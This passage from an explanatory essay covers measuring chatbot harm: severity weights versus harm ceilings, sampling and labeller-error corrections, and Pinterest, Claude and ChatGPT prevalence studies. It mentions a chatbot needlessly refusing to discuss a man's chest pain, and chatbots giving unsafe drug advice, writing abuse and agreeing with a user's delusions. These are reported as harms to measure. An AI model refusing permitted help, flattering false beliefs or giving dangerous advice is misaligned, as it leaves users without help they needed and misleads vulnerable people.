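| Minor harm | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Severe harm | 300 | 50 |

One rule is to maximise average benefit net of harm, with each harmful conversation cancelling one satisfying conversation. Heron easily beats Wren under this rule. Heron also has a lower rate of harmful interactions when both kinds of harm are counted, 0.23% against Wren's 0.61%, even though it causes six times as much severe harm.

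Another way to compare the chatbots is to weight harm by its severity. If a minor harm offsets one satisfying conversation and a severe harm offsets 216, the chatbots score equally. If a severe harm counts for more than that, Wren scores higher.

The last rule requires severe harm to stay below a fixed rate, say 100 cases per million conversations, however satisfied users are. The company can choose among the chatbots that meet this requirement by any other standard it likes.

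| Rule | Heron | Wren | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every harm cancels one satisfying conversation | 847,700 | 793,950 | Heron |
| A severe harm cancels 100 | 818,000 | 789,000 | Heron |
| A severe harm cancels 1,000 | 548,000 | 744,000 | Wren |
| No more than 100 severe harms per million | Fails with 300 | Passes with 50 | Wren |

Severity weights and a ceiling can both favour Wren, but only the weights let Heron offset its severe failures by satisfying more users. At a weight of 400, Wren scores 774,000 and Heron scores 728,000. If a friendlier tone made 90% of Heron's conversations satisfying, its score would rise to 778,000 and it would beat Wren with no fewer severe failures, but it would still fail under the ceiling.

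A ceiling also needs a standard of proof. Wren's true rate is half the ceiling, but a random sample of 30,000 conversations would include at least one severe failure 78% of the time, so Wren would usually fail a test that allowed none. In a sample of 200,000, checkers would typically find about ten, which gives an upper 95% confidence limit of about 85 per million. That is below the ceiling, so Wren would pass. Merck's trial used this kind of standard, which put the burden of proof on Merck to show that the vaccine's upper limit was low enough.

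A regulator also has to choose between limiting the rate of severe harms and limiting the number of victims. With 100 million conversations a day, Wren would cause 5,000 severe harms daily. A small competitor with Heron's rate and 100,000 conversations a day would cause 30. Each user is safer with Wren, but a regulator who can deal with only one company would prevent more harm by improving Wren.

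### Why benefits should count

Some of Heron's extra 50,000 satisfying conversations might prevent severe harm. If 300 of them persuade someone to go to hospital in time, Heron prevents more cases of severe harm than the 250 it adds compared with Wren. Applying the ceiling would then mean choosing Wren, even though it leaves more people badly hurt.

Needless refusals might also explain Wren's low figure. Suppose a man describes chest pain and Wren replies that it can't discuss medical matters. A checker looking for dangerous statements would mark the conversation harmless, even if the man took the reply to mean he could wait. Other people Wren turns away might go to a chatbot with weaker safeguards, or to nobody. A company could count harm from refusals towards the ceiling, but it would have to find out what happened afterwards.

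The withdrawal of the rotavirus vaccine RotaShield shows how much the alternatives matter. Rotavirus killed some 20 to 60 people a year in the United States, where doctors could prevent most severe complications by giving fluids by mouth. The disease was far deadlier in poorer countries. *Balancing safety, efficacy and cost* calls the American withdrawal prudent, but argues that failing to test the vaccine further and use it in developing countries may have led to millions of deaths. *The first rotavirus vaccine and the politics of acceptable risk* (2012), which draws on meeting transcripts and interviews with former officials, concludes that concern for public confidence in vaccines strongly influenced the American decision and that the officials foresaw its effects abroad.

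According to *Removing the Age Restrictions for Rotavirus Vaccination*, ethicists argued after RotaShield that those who withhold a vaccine are as culpable for the resulting deaths as those who give a vaccine that causes deaths, though people may judge deaths from a vaccine more harshly. Health authorities later kept recommending the newer rotavirus vaccines because their benefits outweighed their small risk.

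Ordinary life also involves trading small benefits against rare deaths. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) discusses an example from the philosopher Alastair Norcross in which five million people each drive out to buy headache medicine, at a one-in-a-million risk of dying. On average, five of them will die, yet hardly anyone thinks they should all have stayed at home. The legal scholar Barbara Fried argues in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* (2015) that banning such trades would rule out all action, because almost everything people do puts somebody at some risk. Requiring zero severe failures would likewise rule out every chatbot.

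But these arguments don't justify using the approval share to judge safety. Researchers measured the vaccines' benefits in hospital admissions and deaths, whereas a thumbs-up for a good film recommendation counts as much as one for advice that got an ambulance called in time.

### Why some harm needs a ceiling

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagined a choice between letting an innocent person suffer electric shocks and interrupting a televised match that millions are enjoying. Most people would stop the broadcast however large the audience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contractualism, Scanlon's explanation is that a moral principle has to be justifiable to each individual, and that individuals can object only on their own behalf. No viewer loses anything comparable to what the victim suffers, and the viewers can't add their complaints together. Derek Parfit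 thought Scanlon should drop the restriction on adding complaints, because it also prevents people from helping the many in cases where the numbers plainly matter. Some philosophers let large benefits add up but exclude trivial ones. On that view, the 300 hospital visits would count in Heron's favour but the film recommendations wouldn't.

Scanlon's case differs from a product release because the victim is already suffering. Before release, each user of Heron faces only a 0.03% risk of a severe failure per conversation and might accept it for better answers. After release, about 30,000 of the 100 million conversations each day will go severely wrong. People disagree about whether to judge the risk from the position of a typical user beforehand or an injured one afterwards. But someone known to be at higher risk, like a person in a mental health crisis, can object even before release.

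Consent also matters. Norcross's drivers choose their own risk, while Karl's former colleague had no say in whether a company released the chatbot that wrote the abuse. Requiring everyone's consent would be impossible, since any resident could then stop all driving in their town. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk, Sven Ove Hansson suggests that people have a right not to be put at risk by others, but that this right can be overridden when the risk is part of a fair system that works to their advantage. Drivers endanger each other but all get to drive, whereas the colleague may never use the chatbot and gets little in return.

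Severe harm may also be irreversible. Good answers can't undo a death, however many there are, whereas a user who gets a bad recipe can ask again.

The severity-weighted sum also depends on the rate of the worst failures, for which the evidence is weakest. Suppose a death counts as much as 10,000 satisfying conversations, and 80% of a chatbot's conversations are satisfying. A company checks 30,000 conversations at random and finds no deaths. The true rate could still be 1 in 10,000. At that rate, every 10,000 conversations would include, on average, 8,000 satisfying ones and one death, which would outweigh them. The sample therefore can't establish that the chatbot does more good than harm. A ceiling doesn't remove this uncertainty, but it can require the company to reduce it before release.

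Failures can also happen together, because an update may reach every user within days. Hansson notes that anyone who maximises expected value must prefer a 1 in 100,000 chance of fifty deaths to a 1 in 1,000 chance of one death, since the expected number of deaths is half as large. But it isn't obviously unreasonable to accept the higher expected number to avoid the disaster. In a similar example about fairness, Hansson compares exposing one person to a 90% chance of death with exposing 100 people to a 1% chance each. The first has a lower expected toll, but it singles out one person for nearly all the danger. An average across all conversations likewise doesn't show when a chatbot's failures are concentrated on ten vulnerable users.

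Robert Nozick pointed out that no probability is an obviously correct threshold for violating someone's rights, so any ceiling a company picks will be partly arbitrary. The ceiling should probably depend on who bears the risk. If Heron's 300 severe failures fall evenly on informed users who also get the better answers, the case for releasing it resembles the case for letting people drive. But if most of the failures fall on people like Tom or Karl's former colleague, other users get better answers while these people bear most of the harm. Heron's approval share could be 85% in both cases, so it doesn't show who bears the risk.

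## Estimating the rate of harmful conversations from a random sample

A ceiling of 100 severe harms per million conversations is useful only if the company can estimate how many its chatbot causes. Nobody can read every conversation, so the company has to estimate from a sample. Thumbs ratings make a poor sample because users choose which conversations to rate. In a probability sample, the company gives every conversation a known, nonzero chance of selection, so the sample doesn't depend on users' willingness to rate.

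Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations in the first month of its preview. The company first defines "harmful" in enough detail that two strangers would sort most conversations the same way. A labeller can check "tells the user that two medicines are safe together when a standard reference warns against it", which covers the woman on warfarin, but "dangerous medical advice" is too vague. The company also needs a rule for what counts as one conversation, since a man who returns to the same chat thread every evening for a month could be counted as having one conversation or thirty. It should settle these definitions before anyone sees the results, because afterwards it will be tempted to choose definitions that give a lower rate.

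The company then lists every conversation from the month, whether or not anyone rated it. A conversation missing from the list has no chance of selection, and weighting cannot correct for the omission. Deleted chats, voice calls and business accounts are easy to leave out by accident. Still, the company's job is much easier than a pollster's, because people selected for a survey may decline to answer, while the company already has the text of any conversation it selects.

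In a simple random sample, every conversation has the same chance of selection. If 1,000 of the million are harmful, a sample of 10,000 will contain about ten of them, but five or fifteen would be unsurprising. Even with 10,000 labels, the standard error of the estimated rate is about 32% of the true rate.

### Where to spend 10,000 labels

A company can estimate the rate more precisely if it has some idea which conversations are harmful. Suppose an automated filter gives every conversation a risk score and flags 20,000 of them, which contain 800 of the 1,000 harmful ones. About 4% of flagged conversations are then harmful, compared with 0.02% of the 980,000 unflagged ones. In stratified sampling, the company draws a separate random sample from each group and chooses how many conversations to label in each.

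If 10,000 labels are split equally between flagged and unflagged conversations, labellers check one in four flagged conversations and one in 196 unflagged ones. Each harmful conversation they find therefore has to count as 4 if it was flagged and 196 if it wasn't. If they find 200 in the flagged group and one in the unflagged group, the estimated total is 200 × 4 + 1 × 196 = 996. Without the weights, 201 harmful conversations out of 10,000 would give a rate of 2%, which is 20 times too high.

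| Design | Flagged conversations labelled | Unflagged conversations labelled | Harmful ones found, on average | Standard error, relative to the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | About 200 | About 9,800 | 10 | 32% |
| Equal split | 5,000 | 5,000 | 201 | 21% |
| Best split | About 2,200 | About 7,800 | 89 | 18% |

Labellers find fewer than half as many harmful conversations with the best split as with the equal split, but the estimate is more accurate. This is because the unflagged group contributes about 93% of the variance (the square of the standard error) under the equal split. On average, labellers find one harmful conversation in that group, but 36% of the time they find none and the estimate is near 800. If they find two, it is near 1,200. Another thousand labels in the flagged group would barely help, because the company already knows that group's rate fairly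 well.

The best split gives each group labels in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its labels. This product is 20,000 × 0.196 for the flagged group and 980,000 × 0.0143 for the unflagged group, so about 22% of the labels go to the flagged group and 78% to the unflagged group. The company won't know these standard deviations in advance, but it can estimate them roughly from a small pilot, and a bad guess makes the estimated rate less precise without biasing it. A simple random sample would need about 31,000 labels to match the best split's precision.

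The sample should include unflagged conversations, even though labellers would read thousands of harmless ones to find one or two that are harmful. If all 10,000 labels went to flagged conversations, the company would estimate about 800 harmful conversations, with a narrow 95% interval of roughly 750 to 850 that excludes the true number, 1,000. A filter designed to detect insults and threats might also miss a new problem entirely, such as a chatbot that gently agrees with delusions. If the number of harmful unflagged conversations rose from 200 to 2,000, the company's estimate would still be 800.

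If a better filter caught 950 of the harmful conversations in the same 20,000, the standard error with the best split would fall to about 11%. But estimating how many it misses would still require labels from the unflagged group.

The last step is to calculate a 95% confidence interval. The usual method, taking 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, would give a range of about 650 to 1,350 harmful conversations with the best split. It assumes that the errors follow a bell curve, which is a poor approximation when the estimate depends so much on finding one or two harmful conversations. If labellers find two among the 7,800 unflagged conversations, the exact 95% limits on that group's total are about 30 and 910, so the interval should extend much further above the estimate than below it. Even if they find none, the rule of three gives an upper limit of nearly 380 for that group.

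### Pinterest's daily sample

Pinterest, the image-sharing site, has used a more elaborate version of this design for over a year. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* how the company estimates the share of each day's views that go to posts violating a given policy. The estimate counts views rather than posts, so a post that a million people see counts a million times as much as a post that one person sees.

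Pinterest makes each post's chance of selection roughly proportional to its views multiplied by its risk score, instead of sorting posts into two groups. It adds a small constant to the score so that no post's chance is zero, and a post without a score gets the day's median. An AI model then labels the selected posts. To calculate the rate, Pinterest divides each sampled post's views by its chance of selection, adds up the results for the violating posts, and divides by the same sum for all sampled posts. With these settings the views cancel out, so a post with a risk score of 0.5 counts about a tenth as much as one with a score of 0.05.

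In three policy areas, a sample drawn this way contained 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 times as many violating posts as a sample of the same size drawn by views alone. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, Pinterest can typically detect a relative change of 5 to 6.5% in the rate from one week to the next, such as a rise from 0.100% to 0.106%.

Finding more violations doesn't guarantee a better estimate, as the equal split showed. In a simulation, Dobi and colleagues raised the risk scores to the fourth power, which made the sampling favor high-scoring posts much more strongly. A fifth of the sampled posts then violated the policy, compared with 1.9% under the normal settings, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide because a few low-score posts had very large weights. When they simulated a badly outdated risk score, the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average, though its interval was 63% wider.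 A company can therefore use a mediocre risk score safely as long as it weights the results correctly.

Pinterest's estimated rates correlate only weakly with confirmed user reports. Dobi and colleagues don't publish the correlation, but they note that many harms go unreported and that some users don't report content they went looking for, much as Karl wouldn't complain about the abuse he requested. A thumbs-down can mean almost anything, so it is unlikely to track harm any better than these specific, confirmed complaints.

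Labelling a chatbot's conversations takes more work than labelling posts, because a conversation can last three hours and usually has only one reader, while many people see the same short post. The same sampling and weighting methods still apply.

### Conversations from the same user

Harmful conversations tend to cluster within users, and a sample can give a misleading estimate if the company ignores this. Suppose the million conversations come from 50,000 users with 20 each, and the 1,000 harmful ones come from 100 of those users with ten each.

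The company might select 500 users at random and label all 20 of each person's conversations, which would let labellers see a problem develop over several weeks. But on average, this sample of 10,000 conversations includes only one of the 100 affected users. There is a 37% chance that it includes none, in which case the estimate is zero. If it includes one, the estimate is exactly right, and if it includes two, the estimate is double the true rate. The standard error is about 100% of the true rate, so the 10,000 labels give only about as precise an estimate as 1,000 labels from conversations drawn individually.

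Treating those 10,000 conversations as independent would make the interval far too narrow. The correct calculation uses the differences between users. One common method is to draw many new samples of 500 users from the original 500, with repeats allowed, and measure how much the estimate varies.

Sampling conversations individually avoids this problem when the aim is to describe the preview month, because the standard error is 32% however the harm is spread among users. Clustering still matters for predicting the next month. Chance differences in which users show up could easily move the rate by 10% if 100 users were affected, and could move it by about 32% if ten very heavy users accounted for all 1,000 harmful conversations.

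To estimate the share of users harmed, the company has to sample users, because a sample of conversations over-represents heavy users. It could select users at random and label a sample of each one's conversations, but it would miss some harmed users unless it labelled every conversation of each selected user. Dobi and colleagues suggest a similar two-stage design for estimating how many Pinterest users see violating content each day, but leave the details for later work.

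### When the labeller makes mistakes

People could label 10,000 conversations a month, but companies increasingly use AI models instead, which cut the cost per label by about 95% at Pinterest. We can measure the accuracy of any labeller, human or AI, by its sensitivity, which is the fraction of harmful conversations it marks as harmful, and its false positive rate, which is the fraction of harmless conversations it marks as harmful.

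When harms are rare, the false positive rate affects the estimate far more than the sensitivity does. Suppose an AI model labels a million conversations, 1,000 of them harmful, with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. It marks 900 of the harmful conversations and 999 of the 999,000 harmless ones. The measured rate is about 0.19%, nearly twice the true rate of 0.1%, and more than half of the marked conversations are harmless. If the sensitivity were only 50%, the measured rate would still be too high, at about 0.15%.

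Rogan and Gladen published a correction for this in 1978, for tests that screen people for disease:

*true rate = (measured rate − false positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false positive rate)*

In the example, (0.1899% − 0.1%) ÷ (90% − 0.1%) gives 0.1%, the true rate. But the false positive rate is hard to measure precisely enough. Suppose people check 3,000 harmless conversations and find that the AI model marked three of them. The estimated false positive rate is then 0.1%, with 95% limits of 0.02% and 0.29%. The corrected rate of harm is 0.19% using the lower limit and below zero using the upper one. To estimate the false positive rate to within about a tenth of its value, the company would need about 100 false positives, which means checking about 100,000 harmless conversations.

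The checked conversations also have to resemble the ones the company is measuring. Companies often test labellers on difficult cases, where labelling mistakes are much more common than in ordinary traffic. Dobi and colleagues therefore estimate error rates from a random part of the daily sample. Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected rate until the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, then starts applying the correction. When the measured rate jumps, staff relabel the same posts and send the ones that most affect the rate to experts before treating the rise as real.

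*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate and an AI labeller's error rates together, using a small number of human labels to rule out implausible error rates. This adds a little bias but makes the estimate steadier. Although the method still needs human labels, it reduced the average squared error by up to 9% compared with the alternatives tested, and by up to 30% in a version that grouped cases by the AI labeller's confidence.

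The Rogan–Gladen correction also assumes that the labeller's error rates are the same for every kind of text. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026) reports a case where they differed greatly. On 1.25 million human-labelled news comments, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 wrongly marked as toxic 12% of the harmless comments that didn't contain the word "you", and 51% of those that contained it or similar words four or more times. For a single human rater, the figures were 6% and 10%. Replies deep in a thread address other people more often, so Haiku's labels showed toxicity rising by 0.93 percentage points with each level of replies, while the human labels showed it falling slightly.

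The standard correction made this worse, raising the false trend to 2.02 points per level. When an analyst corrects two groups with the same overall false positive rate, the subtraction cancels out of the comparison and the division magnifies any difference the labeller's mistakes created. Yue didn't find the same bias in conversations with chatbots. But even an AI labeller with high overall agreement with human labellers could easily have other biases there, such as treating any mention of suicide as a sign of harm, and a company that compared topics would mistake the effects of those biases for real differences.

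Yue solves this by using the AI labels to choose which comments people should check, then using the human labels to correct the result. This is stratified sampling again, with the AI label as the risk score. In the example, people would check all 1,899 marked conversations and a random 8,100 of the rest. The standard error would be about 11% of the true rate, and the company wouldn't have to assume anything about the AI model's mistakes.

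The estimate would still depend on the accuracy of the human labellers. Each of the 8,100 unmarked conversations represents about 123 conversations, so if the labellers also had a false positive rate of 0.1%, they would wrongly mark about eight and add nearly 1,000 harmful conversations to the estimate. Eight conversations are few enough for several experts to read carefully. Similarly, Pinterest checks its AI labeller against the majority vote of three people because a single reviewer makes too many mistakes.

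### A week of Claude conversations

Sharma and colleagues found above-average approval in rated Claude conversations where the chatbot risked distorting users' beliefs. They also drew a random sample of 1,499,397 consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. They screened these the same way as the rated conversations, and the larger AI model graded the 110,233 that remained.

About 1,140 conversations, or 0.076% of the sample, were graded as having severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. Severe potential to distort moral judgements or actions was rarer, though each still occurred in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. About one conversation in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user. Signs that users had adopted false beliefs appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that they had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018%. Sharma and colleagues think these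 last two figures are probably underestimates, because people rarely come back to tell a chatbot what happened next. At 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076% would mean 76,000 conversations a day with severe potential to distort the user's view of reality.

The rates varied by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of disempowerment, compared with about 5% for both health and society and culture. For software development, which made up roughly 40% of all conversations, the rate was below 1%. Suppose relationships and lifestyle made up 2% of conversations in a preview and 6% after release, mostly by displacing conversations about software development. The overall rate would rise by about 0.3 percentage points even if the chatbot behaved as before. A company that knew the rate for each subject could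 predict this rise if it could forecast the new mix of subjects.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the screening model on 5,000 conversations that users had rated. It kept 21.6% of them, compared with 7.35% of the random sample. The two sets cover different periods, which may explain some of the gap, but rated conversations appear to be much more personal than typical ones. Using rated conversations to estimate how often these problems occur would probably give far too high a figure.

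With 1.5 million conversations, chance alone would move the 0.076% estimate by only about 6% of its value in either direction. Labelling errors could move it much further. Sharma and colleagues checked the grading model against one person's labels for 50 conversations, each graded on seven scales. The model's grade matched the person's exactly 74% of the time. If the model wrongly graded just 1% of the 110,233 screened conversations as severe, those errors would account for nearly all of the 0.076%. Fifty conversations are too few to rule out a 1% error rate, because even if the model had made no errors on them, its true error rate could have been as high as about 6%.

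The 50 conversations also came from users who had left ratings, and Sharma and colleagues had deliberately oversampled severe cases, so they don't show how the grader performs on ordinary traffic. The screening model erred in the other direction, discarding about 12% of the rated conversations that the full grading would have marked as moderate or severe for some kind of disempowerment. It also left out conversations like Karl's, as it did in the analysis of ratings.

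Sharma and colleagues say their study doesn't offer high-precision estimates. The 0.076% figure is best read as a rough indication that severe cases are rare but not vanishingly rare. The gap between relationships and software is more convincing, because grading errors could produce a gap that large only if they were very different in the two subjects. Yue's results show that this can happen, however. All the figures describe one company's chatbot during one week.

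### OpenAI's estimates for ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) covers rarer and more acute problems, estimating how many users and messages show signs of three kinds of distress.

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05%, including implicit signs of suicidal thoughts |
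| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Sharma and colleagues put the number of weekly ChatGPT users at more than 800 million. The first row would then represent about 560,000 people a week and each of the others about 1.2 million, with some people in more than one row. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) puts the number of weekly users at over 900 million but doesn't update the percentages. If the percentages hadn't changed, about 630,000 people a week would have been showing possible signs of psychosis or mania by February 2026.

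OpenAI warns that small differences in how it measures such rare events can change the results considerably. It compares the problem to a test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. A false positive rate of 0.01% would produce all of the 0.01% of messages in the first row. OpenAI gave no intervals or error rates for its labelling system with these estimates, so readers can't tell how many of the flagged messages are false alarms.

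These figures count people in distress, many of whom may have received a good answer. Estimating the rate of harmful conversations also requires knowing how often ChatGPT responded badly to these people. OpenAI estimates that an October 2025 update reduced the rate of inadequate responses in difficult mental-health conversations by 65%, but doesn't say what the rate was before. It could have fallen from 10% to 3.5%, for example, or from 1% to 0.35%.

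OpenAI publishes absolute scores from tests it runs before release. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), an automated grader judged 27.3% of the August version's answers to mental-health prompts acceptable, against 92.6% for the October version. OpenAI built the test around cases that its models were handling badly, and says that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". The scores are therefore useful for comparing versions, but they can't show how often people receive a bad answer.

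### Privacy

The strongest reason not to sample conversations at random is that people tell chatbots things they wouldn't tell a friend. Claude users who give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down share the conversation by doing so, but people in a random sample haven't chosen to share theirs. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that goes through millions of ChatGPT messages, and a woman called Sarah who used to feel that she read people's diaries for a living.

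For the random sample, Sharma and colleagues read only AI-written summaries of groups of similar conversations. This protected users but meant nobody could check whether the conversations graded as severe really were, which is presumably why they validated the grader on rated conversations instead.

A company could ask permission and sample only from users who agree, but the sample would again have volunteer bias. If 80% of conversations come from users who agree, and 0.1% of those are harmful, the overall rate is still unknown because it depends on the other 20%. If 0.5% of those are harmful, the overall rate is 0.18%. The company could at least publish the share of conversations it left out, so that readers could calculate the overall rate under their own assumptions.

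A reasonable compromise is to have AI models label every conversation and let people read only the ones they flag and a small random sample of the rest, after software has removed names and other identifying details. In the example, strangers would still read 10,000 of the million private conversations, and some users could still be recognised, so the company should tell users that this happens. Whether the intrusion is justified depends partly on the harm. It is easier to justify when looking for chatbots that encourage suicide than for ones that give bad shopping advice.

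### Disputed definitions

Even with a random sample, people can disagree about what counts as harm. OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists to judge ChatGPT's responses in serious mental-health situations, and the clinicians agreed with each other only 71 to 77% of the time. Given that disagreement, a rate with two decimal places may suggest more precision than the definition of harm allows.

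One remedy is for a company to publish three rates from the same sample: the share of conversations that at least one of three experts considered harmful, the share that a majority did, and the share that all three did. If the results were 0.15%, 0.10% and 0.04%, readers would know that the rate depends heavily on whose judgement they accept. For example, if an exhausted user begs a chatbot to "just decide for me" and it gives a firm answer, the conversation might count as harmful under the first measure but not the third.

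Definitions also change over time, which can create false trends. Pinterest records each version of its policies and sometimes relabels old samples under new rules to keep the rates comparable. A company can relabel old conversations only if it still has them. Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude conversations for a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues had to use rated conversations, which it keeps longer, to study changes over the previous year.

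### Companies that measure themselves

Companies choose the definition, draw the sample, run the labeller and decide what to publish. Pinterest keeps its absolute rates confidential, so its published results show that the method works but not how much harmful content people see. In the Claude study, Claude models graded the Claude conversations and may share some of the chatbot's blind spots. Two of the study's four authors worked at Anthropic. The study still reported findings unflattering to the company and included its grading instructions, which other companies could use on their own chatbots.

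Outsiders can test chatbots without access to private conversations. In August 2026, the research organisation Transluce published an evaluation of 77 versions of AI systems from several companies, using more than 50,000 simulated conversations with users in crisis. OpenAI and Anthropic provided anonymised information about how people use their chatbots for mental-health support, which made the simulations more realistic. Newer models responded much better to obvious crises but sometimes struggled with role-play and creative writing about suicide. The simulations are valuable evidence of how chatbots respond to crises, but they can't show how many crises occur.

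An auditor would need access to some, but not all, of the company's records to estimate the rate. The company could commit in advance to a definition of a harmful conversation and give the auditor a list of conversation numbers without the text. The auditor would check the length of the list against the company's traffic records to make sure it was complete, and choose a random sample. The auditor's own labellers could then read a few hundred of the sampled conversations on the company's premises, including some the company had labelled harmless.

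## Finding harms that conversation records do not show

An auditor who read the warfarin user's conversation would see the chatbot's wrong advice and her thanks. The record wouldn't show that she took the remedy, so the auditor couldn't rule out that a pharmacist had stopped her from buying it. Nor would it show whether she had a blood clot a month later. Karl's conversation includes the abusive messages but doesn't show how they affected his former colleague. Tom's shows three hours of agreement about a family plot, but not whether he has stopped answering his sister's calls.

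Advice can also look sensible in a transcript but turn out badly because the user left out an important fact. Other harms develop over weeks. Someone who asks for recipes and spreadsheet help every evening may be seeing less of their friends, and no single conversation would show it.

People seem to act on what chatbots tell them. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 2,302 people in the UK, most of whom spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of these people said they had followed its advice, as did 62% of those with the most serious problems. Only 0.09% of the chatbot's messages contained potentially harmful advice, and a filter replaced those before anyone saw them. Someone reading the transcripts would therefore have found almost nothing wrong,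 but could not have known which advice people had followed or how it had worked out.

### Asking at random, and asking later

Users decide whether and when to press a thumbs button. A company could instead pick conversations at random, then decide when to contact the people who had them and what to ask. The wording matters as much as the random selection, because the woman on warfarin would probably still approve of the chatbot's answer if someone asked whether she liked it. Asking "Did you do anything differently because of this conversation, and what happened?" is more likely to reveal the harm.

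Asking users right after a conversation works for insults and obvious mistakes, which they remember best then. But most consequences appear later, and first impressions can mislead. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had about 2,000 British adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. Some got a warm version that behaved like a friend, and others got a cold, formal one. After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to four points. A company that asked only on the first day would have overestimated the warm chatbot's advantage a month later.

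Questioning users right after a conversation can also make a chatbot look worse than it is. In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, people who had just discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than people who had chatted about hobbies, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up.

While a company waits to ask users about harm, some forget what the chatbot told them, blame it for something else or stop using the product. The right delay depends on the harm, since the effects of a bad medicine combination might appear within weeks and a damaged friendship might take months. A company could randomly assign users to get the question on the same day, after a week or after a month. If similar shares of each group responded, differences between the groups' answers would mostly reflect the delay.

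Inviting users at random removes self-selection from the invitation, but people can still ignore it. The National Research Council's *Studies of Welfare Populations* (2002) explains that the statistical guarantees of random sampling apply to the whole group selected, not to the subset who answer. If 70% of those invited ignore the question, the company has much the same problem as with thumbs ratings. But it has a complete list of the people who didn't answer, so it can follow up with them.

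### Pursuing a few of the silent

In a 1946 article, which a journal excerpted as *The Problem of Nonresponse in Sample Surveys* (2004), the American statisticians Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz proposed posting questionnaires to a random sample and then sending interviewers to a random subsample of the people who hadn't replied. Postal questionnaires were cheap, but many people ignored them, while interviewers got more answers but cost much more.

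Suppose a chatbot company asks 10,000 randomly chosen users whether a conversation in the past month led to harm. Only 3,000 (30%) answer, and 30 of those (1%) report harm. The company then picks 700 of the 7,000 users who didn't answer at random, and phones them and offers payment until they all answer. Twenty-one of the 700 (3%) report harm.

Each of the 700 stands for ten silent users, so the company estimates that 210 of the 7,000 came to harm. Adding the original 30 gives 240 out of 10,000, or 2.4%. The same calculation in percentages is:

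*(30% × 1%) + (70% × 3%) = 2.4%*

Without the follow-up, the company would have reported 1%, with a 95% interval of about 0.6% to 1.4% that excludes the better estimate. Pooling everyone who answered would also give the wrong figure, 1.4% (51 reports from 3,700 people), because it gives far too little weight to the majority who had stayed silent.

The weighted estimate has a 95% interval of roughly 1.5% to 3.3%, which is wide for a survey of 10,000 people. Most of the uncertainty comes from pursuing only 700 of the 7,000. Pursuing all of them would narrow the interval to about 2.1% to 2.7%, at ten times the cost.

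Some people will refuse to answer however often the company calls. Suppose only 500 of the 700 answer, and 15 of them (3%) report harm. The other 200 represent 2,000 of the original 10,000 users, so the overall rate of harm depends on what happened to them.

| Share of refusers harmed | Overall rate of harm |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8% |
| 3%, like the others in the follow-up | 2.4% |
| 10% | 3.8% |
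| All | 21.8% |

The data can't show which row is right. Rao (1986), in *Ratio estimation with subsampling the nonrespondents*, calls such people the "Hard-Core" and suggests estimators for samples that include them, but any estimate of the harm they suffered depends on an assumption. The follow-up still helps a great deal, because from the first 3,000 answers alone, the true rate could have been anywhere between 0.3% and 70.3%.

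Statistical agencies use this method routinely. According to the research organisation NORC, the US Census Bureau contacts households for its American Community Survey by post, then by telephone, and then selects a subsample of those it still hasn't reached. *Subsampling for Non-Response Follow-Up in Social Surveys* (Mather, Boulet and Brennan, 2024) describes how the Canadian Social Survey twice limited its phone calls to a random subsample to save money. A chatbot company could message users in the app first, then phone only a subsample of those who don't reply. It should use the same wording in both, though people might still admit less to an interviewer than they would in the app.

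### Trials that measure what changes

A survey couldn't show that the chatbot caused what people reported, even if everyone answered. Luettgau and colleagues gave participants short questionnaires for depression and anxiety before the conversation and again at the follow-up. About 6 to 8% got markedly worse in every group, including the people who had only discussed hobbies. A company that followed up only the people who had asked for advice might have blamed the chatbot for all of it. A trial avoids this mistake by randomly assigning people to different experiences and comparing the results.

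*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a well-known four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers assigned people to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with an expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked, which made nine groups. Participants were to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day, and each week they answered questions about loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use. The 981 people who finished exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the chatbot.

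The March 2025 version reported that people who used either voice ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent than those who typed, and that these advantages faded with heavy use. A later version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports in its abstract that the assigned conditions had no significant effects. The trial therefore gives little reason to think any of these designs is safer than another.

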